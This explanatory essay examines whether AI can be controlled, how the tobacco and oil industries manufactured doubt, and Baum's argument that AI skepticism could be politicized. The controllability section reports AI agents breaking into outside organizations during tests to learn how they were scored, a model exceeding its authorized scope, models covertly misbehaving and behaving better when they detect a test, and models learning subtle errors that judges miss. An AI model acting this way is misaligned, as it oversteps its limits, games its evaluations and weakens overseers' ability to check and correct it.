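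This is sensible advice, and it resembles how companies now test each model before releasing it. The comparison with children is weaker. A human baby is born with the beginnings of empathy and depends on other people for years. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post observed that some people become sociopaths despite a normal upbringing, which suggests that good character depends partly on innate drives. A machine might not have those drives. Watching a machine's behavior to check its values also doesn't work well if the machine can detect that it is being tested. And the baby-like stage helps only if it lasts long enough for the teachers to notice their mistakes.

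### Could we just turn it off?

In 1951, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought we should still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks 2019). More recently, a writer for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, said in a parenthesis that anyone who notices an AI manufacturing paperclips should pull the plug.

Switching off a dangerous AI works if people notice the danger in time, are able to switch it off and are willing to do so. Yampolskiy compares such an AI to a computer virus, which nobody can turn off because copies are running on other people's machines. People may also be unwilling to switch off a system they depend on. A hospital that relies on AI to schedule its operations can't switch it off without harming patients, so the most useful systems will be the hardest to give up. An off switch is still worth having,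 but its usefulness is limited by how well people can monitor the AI and recognize when to switch it off.

### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more technical case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Pope had just won a $50,000 prize for an essay against the theory that an AI's abilities might suddenly advance faster than its human values, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, as quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

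Belrose and Pope argued that an AI is much easier to control than a person. Its developers decide everything it sees during training. They can also inspect and directly adjust the numbers that produce its behavior, which is why Belrose and Pope called AI a "white box". Parents and governments can't do that with a brain. In reply to Byrnes, Belrose added that developers can also run many experiments on the same system, interrupt its reasoning, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

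These are real advantages, and Marks agreed with most of them. But *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that there is a huge gap between having access to the numbers and understanding them, and that research on closing it is slow. Two years later, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) still described his industry as growing powerful systems "that we do not fully understand."

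Marks worried mainly about what developers reward. They adjust a model toward answers that look good to the people or programs judging it. This produces good work when the judges can tell good work from bad, but a model that knows far more than they do may learn to produce subtle errors that they miss. He was optimistic about models not much smarter than people, but thought the essay said too little about models that are much smarter.

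For smarter machines, Belrose and Pope argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so the process can continue to very high levels of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion, thought this would work if each generation really shared its makers' aims and could pass them on, but might fail if people had only put enough safeguards around each generation to stop it from causing a catastrophe. AIs that behaved well only because humans could check their work might stop doing so once the work became too hard to check, and people couldn't rely on them to control their successors. Greenblatt put the risk of catastrophe at perhaps 15 percent even for systems with exactly human abilities, because companies would run so many of them at such high speeds.

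### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary institutions can keep AI under control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, perhaps indefinitely, but deny that capability automatically turns into power, meaning the ability to change the world. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable machine will become powerful, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from becoming powerful.

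They think that slow adoption makes this easier. After somebody invents a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Where mistakes can kill people, caution slows adoption even more. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because nobody could put cars that drove badly on the roads just to gather data. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

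A dangerous system would therefore have to prove itself in many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that a company sends to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. They would add safeguards that engineers already use elsewhere:

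- auditors who test a system before and after its release
- monitoring that alerts people when behavior departs from what they expect
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit
- "least privilege", the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires

None of these requires a machine with good values. Companies would have commercial reasons to use them because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license. They acknowledge that competition did not have this effect in social media, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

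They don't claim that catastrophic misalignment is impossible. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. This is an odd choice for reassurance, because the astronomers took the 2 percent seriously enough to make those measurements and knew how to make them.

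The most detailed reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but one survey found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without approval. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The group also recalls that the chatbot built into the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

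These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they trust it to do alone. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still in charge of the patient. But the AI Futures Project's argument doesn't depend on hospitals moving fast. The project is concerned mainly with AI companies, governments and armies, and above all with companies that use AI to build better AI, which face few regulators and have no old factories to redesign.

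Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the claim that people can stay in control without technical breakthroughs. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. People would then keep the authority to overrule those systems but might seldom have a good reason to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they did not mean "normal" to trivialize the challenge, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

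Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their objection has merit, but the result still weakens their general claim that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

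### What did the agents of 2025 and 2026 show?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, from 11 to 13 July 2026, is relevant to almost every argument above. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. People could still stop the agents, but didn't know they needed to until a week after the attack ended.

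METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. LeCun and Zador could fairly say that this is not a drive to dominate. But it does look like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents broke into another company as a means of passing a test.

The incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They say that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and they expect tests to expose a badly behaved system while the stakes are low. But these agents did their damage during a test, to a company that had not agreed to take part. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organizations during tests. Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly, so ordinary care would have helped, but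 a safety plan has to allow for such mistakes.

OpenAI's next step fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since they would expect a company to hold back an unreliable product. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision also means that the problem had lasted through the summer, even though OpenAI had every reason to fix it.

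In a 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic rated the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as very low, though not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating. But the rating applies to particular models and rests partly on what they can't yet do, so it is weak evidence about the risk from a much more capable machine.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported that training the model o3 to reason about rules against deception cut its rate of covert misbehavior in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. This is the kind of correction that Goertzel and Belrose expected to be possible. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and models behave better when they recognize a test, so some of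 the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they could tell when the model had misbehaved.

This evidence fits a modest version of the claim about control, that people can usually control systems whose work they can check if they monitor them closely and are prepared to withdraw them even when that causes losses. This covers most of the AI now in use and is a good reason to adopt the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But a superintelligence would by definition do much of its work at a level that people couldn't check themselves. They would have to rely on other machines to check it, and nobody has yet shown that those machines would be trustworthy.

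## How did the tobacco and fossil fuel industries manufacture doubt?

A company that wants to avoid regulation may find a skeptic's argument useful whether or not it is right. Some scholars fear that AI companies will use doubt about superintelligence the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used doubt about the harm their products caused. The best-known history of those campaigns is *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

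### How strong was the evidence against cigarettes?

Doctors suspected that cigarettes caused cancer well before the industry began its campaign. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper connecting smoking with lung cancer in 1939, and that an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association confirmed the connection in 1950. The same year, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, against 27 of the others, so the odds of having the disease were about 14 times as high for smokers. In late 1953, American researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given 44 percent of them skin cancer.

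This evidence was strong but not yet conclusive. The hospital studies relied on patients' memories of how much they had smoked, and nobody had published a large study that followed smokers and nonsmokers to see who fell ill. Even after such studies appeared, the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that a gene might make people both fond of smoking and prone to lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and he was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his argument still needed an answer, which Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave in 1959. If smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, a hidden cause that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a cause.

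The tobacco industry's campaign began when a reasonable person could still ask for more research. It continued for decades after 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and there was little room for honest doubt.

### The tobacco campaign

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and asked for help from John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to support science instead of shunning it. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which promised to help pay for research into tobacco and health. The sugar industry had provided a model in 1943, when it set up a foundation to fund favorable research. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific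 Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

The committee's scientific head was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who believed that cancer came from inherited weakness. He may well have been sincere. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which an industry funds scientists whose honest views already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, so their views gain influence without anyone falsifying a result. Tobacco companies also promoted sound research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes.

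Journalists, including the broadcaster Edward Murrow, helped the tobacco industry by presenting the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer as a debate between two groups of scientists.

In private, the companies expressed much less doubt. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including his, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The most famous document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo, which contains the words "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. As long as people thought that experts disagreed, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and legislators had a reason to wait, so the companies did not need to win the scientific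 argument.

In 1999 the US government sued nine tobacco companies and two of their trade organizations under a racketeering law meant mainly for organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on the case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in 2006. She found that over about fifty years the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and in particular that they had:

- denied that smoking causes disease, although they knew that it does
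- denied that nicotine is addictive while controlling how much of it cigarettes delivered
- sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise
- marketed to young people and denied doing so
- hidden the dangers of secondhand smoke and suppressed research

This was a civil case, so nobody went to prison, but Kessler had to find deliberate fraud, not just one-sided advertising. An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the research committee and two other industry bodies, and that Kessler banned the companies from recreating them.

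### What Exxon and Mobil wrote, and what they advertised

In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, accused the journalists of cherry-picking and challenged people to read the documents for themselves. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted this challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They read 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements that look like editorials) from the New York Times, and recorded whether each one acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position.

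They considered it reasonable to doubt that the world was warming until 1990, and that humans were responsible until 1995, so they did not count those earlier doubts against the company. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first reached each conclusion.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
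|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Publications without peer review | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil." Two years earlier, the IPCC had found a "discernible human influence on global climate," in a chapter that Exxon's leading climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had contributed to. Another advertorial, from 2000, used temperatures from the Sargasso Sea to play down the human influence. Lloyd Keigwin, who had reconstructed those temperatures, called this "very misleading" because one part of the Atlantic doesn't represent the planet.

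The 80 percent figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt, and nearly all of the documents date from before 1990. Without that allowance, only 3 of 18 simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 4 expressed doubt about it and 11 did both. A 1982 Exxon briefing, for example, found no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Exxon's managers had therefore received a heavily qualified warning. The advertorials repeated the qualifications and mostly left out the warning, at a time when scientists had become much surer of it.

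### The company's objections

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and called Supran and Oreskes activists. In 2020 Vijay Swarup, a vice president of the company, published more specific criticisms in the same journal. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that they had compared advertisements by Mobil with documents by Exxon, which were separate companies until 1999. This objection is serious because if one company wrote the candid memos and another ran the advertisements expressing doubt, neither necessarily contradicted itself.

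Supran and Oreskes responded to the objection in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), citing a 1983 report by Mobil. The report described "considerable scientific uncertainty", but also warned that seas could rise by 15 to 20 feet and that public alarm might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Their *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* (2020) reported that Mobil had done mainstream climate research while its advertisements attacked that science. They also found that Exxon itself had spread doubt, and that the practice had continued after the merger. This mostly answers the objection, although the internal record remains much fuller for Exxon than for Mobil.

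Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3 percent of the advertorials and took them from a collection that Greenpeace had compiled. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4 percent of all the advertorials took any position on climate change, and that they had now examined 1,448 advertisements.

His third criticism came from Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of document analysis whom ExxonMobil had paid to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports that she objected to Supran and Oreskes classifying the documents themselves, because they knew what each one was and had long campaigned on the subject. Supran and Oreskes answered, correctly, that the company had hired her and that her review had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but neither point shows that she was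 wrong. The two researchers had each classified 36 of the documents independently and agreed on 89 percent of the overall positions, but two people with the same expectations can make the same mistakes.

Outside readers who didn't know the source of each passage would have made better judges. Still, a gap between 83 and 12 percent is very large for such bias to explain. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), the researchers' Los Angeles Times article, points out that the study came with 121 pages of supporting material. Anyone can therefore check the judgments.

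Neuendorf also said that the study had no data on how the public received the advertisements, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. She was right, and the reply did not address this point. The study is good evidence that the companies published misleading advertisements, but it doesn't show how many people believed them.

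### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 16 temperature projections from 12 documents, seven of them internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five of them scientific papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, often with outside researchers. The study compared each projection with temperatures measured later, up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

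Between 63 and 83 percent of the warming projections by Exxon's scientists were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists predicted. Exxon's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Meanwhile, the company's public statements disparaged climate models.

Exxon's managers knew in 1982 that their own scientists broadly agreed with scientists elsewhere, so the company could not later credibly claim that it had been working from different evidence. The managers could not have known, however, that their scientists' graph would prove accurate over the next four decades.

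### Think tanks and skeptical books

Oil companies also had allies who opposed regulation on principle. Of 141 books promoting environmental skepticism published between 1972 and 2005, 130 had ties to conservative think tanks, according to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*. Dunlap and Jacques (2013), in *Climate Change Denial Books And Conservative Think Tanks*, found that at least 90 percent of books denying climate change had apparently not been peer-reviewed.

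The money is harder to trace. *Foundations of climate change denial* (Jacques and Dunlap, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 organizations in the movement against climate policy had a total income of more than $7 billion from 2003 to 2010. But that figure includes all their income, and many of them also worked on other subjects. A tie between an author and a think tank also doesn't show that an oil company paid for the author's book. Some of these authors would probably have opposed environmental rules without being paid.

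Oreskes and Conway follow a few scientists who took part in both campaigns. Starting in 1979, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research. He later chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed global warming. In 1996 he accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that Kheshgi had contributed to, of corrupting peer review. Santer had changed the text in response to reviewers' comments, as the IPCC's rules required.

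Such attacks later became routine. Jacques and Dunlap describe accusations against climate scientists' integrity as a major theme of the literature, especially after 2009, when someone published emails stolen from a British university. They also summarize an analysis of about 255,000 documents by think tanks and bloggers, which found that the think tanks increasingly argued that climate policies wouldn't work. Arguing against policies is closer to ordinary lobbying, since a person can accept all of climate science and still think a particular tax is a bad idea.

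### A checklist

A doubt campaign is an organized, funded effort to make the evidence of a product's harm look unsettled. The two industries' records suggest six features to look for.

| Feature | Example | Essential to a doubt campaign? | Common in ordinary lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge that contradicts public statements | Tobacco companies on nicotine | No, but it is the best evidence of deceit | No |
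| Money spent on producing doubt about harm | Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Yes | No |
| Front groups or recruited experts | Little; think tanks | No | Yes |
| An audience of officials and the public instead of scientists | Advertorials in the New York Times | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on individual researchers | Seitz on Santer | No | Sometimes |
| A demand for more evidence before any rule | Mobil's 1997 advertorial | No | Yes |

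Paying for doubt is the only part of these campaigns that is both essential and unusual. Every industry pays for research, and commissioning a study of what a new rule would cost is ordinary lobbying. A company starts a doubt campaign when it pays to make a known or suspected harm look uncertain. The audience matters too, because a company that raises its doubts only with scientists, in journals where they can respond, is taking part in science.

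A company could believe its own doubts and still pay to spread them, so manufacturing doubt does not require private knowledge that the doubts are unfounded. But Kessler's finding of fraud depended on such knowledge, which is also the hardest feature to observe from outside. The public learned what the tobacco companies knew only through leaks and lawsuits, decades after the campaign began, so failing to find incriminating documents early on proves very little.

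A demand for more evidence is often reasonable, as it was for cigarettes in 1953. It becomes suspicious when no result would satisfy the people making it. Asking who paid a researcher is not in itself an attack. Supran and Oreskes asked this about Neuendorf, and ExxonMobil could ask it about them, since the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their 2017 study and both researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies.

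Companies can also delay regulation without disputing any science. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company which showed that the industry knew its voluntary marketing codes were ineffective. The industry promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

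## What is the argument that AI skepticism could serve the same purpose?

Seth Baum, who studied global warming before he turned to AI, thought the two debates had a lot in common. In each, some of the world's largest and most profitable companies were helping to create a risk of global catastrophe. Baum noted in *October Newsletter* in 2018 that hardly anyone had examined how people argue about AI, though many researchers had done so for global warming.

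### Baum's argument

Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, considers whether companies and others could use doubt about superintelligence as the tobacco industry used doubt about cancer. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Companies with risky and profitable products have often spread doubt about the risks in order to avoid regulation.
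2. Superintelligence may be both risky and profitable, and some of the world's largest companies are working on AGI, its likely precursor.
3. If governments seriously considered restricting this work, the companies would have a motive to spread doubt about superintelligence.
4. They would also have the means, because they are rich and there are already plenty of skeptics to quote.
5. The doubt would be hard to dispel, because nobody can yet test a superintelligence.
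6. So there is substantial potential for companies to use skepticism about superintelligence politically, and the possibility deserves study now.

Baum's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be dangerous, or even possible, so it can't be used to show that a skeptic is mistaken. He takes no side on those questions and allows that the skeptics may be right. Even if they are wrong, he says, regulation might do more harm than good, and a campaign against it would then be useful. He expects harm only because earlier campaigns of this kind tended to cause it.

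The first premise is true, but we can't infer from it how likely AI companies are to behave the same way, because Baum's examples come from histories of industries that ran such campaigns. An industry that had the same motive but didn't run a campaign wouldn't appear in those histories.

Baum also looked for signs of how AI companies might behave. The founders of Facebook and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, held most of the voting power, so they could resist shareholders who wanted a campaign. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found that they mostly shared the views of American liberals but disliked regulation. Employees of AI companies gave mainly to Democrats, while the companies themselves had begun to give more to Republicans. He inferred that a company might support a campaign that its own engineers opposed, much as ExxonMobil advertised doubts that its scientists didn't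 share.

### What makes skepticism political?

Baum defines intellectual skepticism as doubt voiced to understand a subject better, and politicized skepticism as doubt voiced publicly for some other purpose. When that purpose is to protect a risky and profitable product, usually from regulation, he calls it risk-profit politicized skepticism. Other kinds have nothing to do with profit, as when religious activists dispute evolution to defend their faith.

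These definitions concern a speaker's purpose, so politicized doubt can be sincere and even correct. For example, a professor might sincerely believe that superintelligence is centuries away. She might say so at a conference to find out whether her colleagues can fault her reasoning, then repeat it to a parliamentary committee to protect her research grant. Her skepticism would be intellectual at the conference and politicized before the committee. If she also hoped the committee would test her reasoning, her skepticism there would be both.

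Baum accepts that the distinction is often blurry in practice. Scholars want to understand the world, but they also want promotions, and some want to make the world better. Their interests can shape their opinions without their noticing. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Such a man isn't lying, but in Baum's view he fails by settling on a conclusion before doing the analysis.

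Lying is a further step, and Baum cites evidence of it only from industries other than AI. He cites the court ruling that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. He also cites a report that the presidents of five energy companies admitted, off the record, that climate change was a problem and that competition forced them to suppress the truth about it.

### Who might be doing it already?

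Baum found hints of politicized skepticism among academics, public intellectuals and company leaders.

The academics' likely motive was to protect their field's funding and reputation. Earlier grand predictions had failed and AI winters had followed, so a researcher who remembered those winters might play down superintelligence for fear that more hype would bring another. The computer scientist Peter Bentley came close to saying this in a 2018 report for the European Parliament. He warned that large claims attract publicity, investment and new regulation, and that disappointment then follows until "another AI Winter destroys progress." He told readers to marvel at the specialists who build AI and not to fear it.

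Bentley's warning shows what he hoped to prevent, but not why he doubted superintelligence. Someone who thinks a bank is sound will also want to prevent a run on it, and will say both. Baum thought that this motive had weakened by 2018, when AI was booming and researchers could easily find work, but that another AI winter could revive it.

Yampolskiy reports a more direct sign of concern about money. After he and a co-author wrote about how somebody might build a malevolent AI on purpose, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about the paper's effect on the development and funding of AI research. He doesn't say that they denied the danger. Fear for funding may therefore lead researchers to keep quiet more than to express skepticism, and those who keep quiet are much harder to count.

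Baum's example of a public intellectual is Steven Pinker. Some observers had compared Pinker to well-known climate skeptics, who also tended to be senior scholars from unrelated fields. In 2018 Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI, partly because the concept was "barely coherent." Baum had just counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker taught, though he conceded that Pinker might well not have known about them. The philosopher Émile Torres suggested that Pinker wanted to protect his story that science and technology bring progress. Baum thought so too, but acknowledged that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Pinker's mistake about the projects doesn't show what his motives were, because people also get facts wrong when they don't check them.

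The company leaders were Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had both expressed skepticism about superintelligence. One commentator guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to see software as "always friendly and tame," since the idea that computers are inherently risky could hurt his business. Facebook was under pressure at the time over fake news and elections, so he had some reason to play down the risks of computers generally. Baum said this might be mere conjecture.

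Baum concluded that people sometimes used skepticism about superintelligence politically, but far less than they used climate skepticism. He found no advertising campaigns or other expensive operations, and few attacks on worried researchers. The AI companies showed hints of politicized skepticism, "but not to any significant extent." Compared with the checklist drawn from tobacco and oil, his evidence included motives and suggestive remarks, but no money spent on producing doubt.

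### Only two of 45 projects

Baum also reported evidence against his own worry. Only two of the 45 AGI projects he had counted dismissed concerns about the technology's risks, and some of the others were outspoken about those risks.

The other 43 were not necessarily worried. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) relied entirely on published information, so a project that published nothing about risk could not count as dismissive. Baum warned that the projects' real attributes might differ from their published ones. For example, most of the corporate projects did not mention profit as a goal, though many presumably wanted to make one. The survey also missed many projects, as Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found when they repeated it in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They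 counted 72, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Both surveys found that corporate projects were more active on safety than academic ones. If profit were the main source of skepticism, we would expect the reverse. But a company that expects regulation has a reason to publish safety research whatever its leaders believe. Baum compares this to "greenwashing," in which a polluting company advertises its care for the environment. Even if the people working on AGI are sincerely worried, the company that employs them could still promote skepticism in public.

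### Why would it work?

Baum thought that doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than doubt about tobacco or the climate. He gave four reasons:

- **The experts have a stake.** The people who know most about AI are often the people who build it. Baum says it is as if the agronomists who cultivate tobacco had studied whether smoking causes cancer.
- **Honest skeptics are plentiful.** Many computer scientists doubted superintelligence without any payment from industry, which makes them more persuasive. A company could simply quote them.
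- **The uncertainty is hard to resolve.** A simple laboratory experiment can show how greenhouse gases trap heat. Nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist, and building one in order to test it might be the catastrophe.
- **Some of the companies control what people read.** Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu could influence public opinion in ways that cigarette companies could not.

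Control of the media gives companies a power that their critics lack, but the other three reasons can also help people who spread alarm. An engineer who builds AI is persuasive when he says it is dangerous, as Jacob Coxon's 150 million views showed. People who spread alarm can quote honest worriers as easily as companies can quote honest skeptics, and nobody can run an experiment to prove the worriers wrong. Baum knew that people could also politicize belief in superintelligence, and left that subject to future research. He compared it to nuclear power, whose medical harms are smaller than many people believe. The fossil fuel industry could profit from exaggerating those harms.

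A campaign to spread doubt about superintelligence would also be harder to detect, because the question is hard to resolve. Once the evidence on smoking was overwhelming, anyone who still called the question open looked suspicious. Doubt about superintelligence could last for decades without anyone paying for it.

### Does conflict of interest explain the skeptics?

Yampolskiy goes further than Baum. He treats conflict of interest as one of the causes of skepticism, alongside ignorance and the wrong kind of expertise, and calls the conflict "unquestionable." The careers, reputations and stock options of AI researchers and executives depend on unobstructed progress. He thinks they fear that any concession about safety would lead to expensive precautions, a moratorium or an outright ban. Tobacco and oil companies had similar fears and, he points out, assured the public that their products were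 safe.

The conflict of interest exists, and anyone testifying about AI should disclose it. But Yampolskiy doesn't show how much skepticism it explains. A researcher could test this by tracking whether people's opinions change as they join and leave AI companies. The surveys of AGI projects are weaker evidence, and they don't support his argument.

A conflict of interest makes what a person says less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose an independent expert would call superintelligence safe 80 percent of the time if it were safe, and 20 percent of the time if it were dangerous. An executive with a lot of stock would call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe, and 76 percent of the time if it were dangerous. The figures below are for a listener who starts out undecided and hears from only the expert or only the executive.

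| | Listener's confidence after hearing "it's safe" | Listener's confidence after hearing "it's dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% that it is safe | 80% that it is dangerous |
| Executive | 56% that it is safe | 83% that it is dangerous |

The executive's reassurance is nearly worthless, since we would probably have heard it anyway. The same executive's warning is slightly better evidence than the expert's, because it goes against the executive's interest. (If warnings also help to sell the product, as some critics of the AI companies believe, this advantage disappears.)

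Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, as Yampolskiy admits about himself, so a listener should discount their warnings too. He suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field could judge the evidence for particular claims. This seems inconsistent with his complaints about non-experts, but it is a good idea because it would address both conflicts of interest.

### Calls for "evidence-based" policy

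People can campaign to delay AI regulation without mentioning superintelligence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize people who want governments to hold off on strict AI rules until there is compelling evidence of harm. Their examples include Governor Newsom's veto message, an essay by Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers.

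Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is essential, but they argue that demanding too much of it too early can repeat what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook." In this playbook, an industry promotes slanted research that casts doubt on a risk, then says there isn't enough evidence to act. They say this happened with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. To show the resemblance, they print three short passages and ask readers to guess who said them. The speakers are a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer opposing action on the climate in 1990, and members of Congress objecting in 2024 to the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

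The passages sound alike, but someone who was right to wait would sound the same. A call for more research on cigarettes was reasonable in 1953 but not in 1965, because the evidence had changed, though the speakers could have used the same words both times. To find out whether the members of Congress were behaving like the tobacco industry, we would have to examine the evidence about AI, not just compare quotations.

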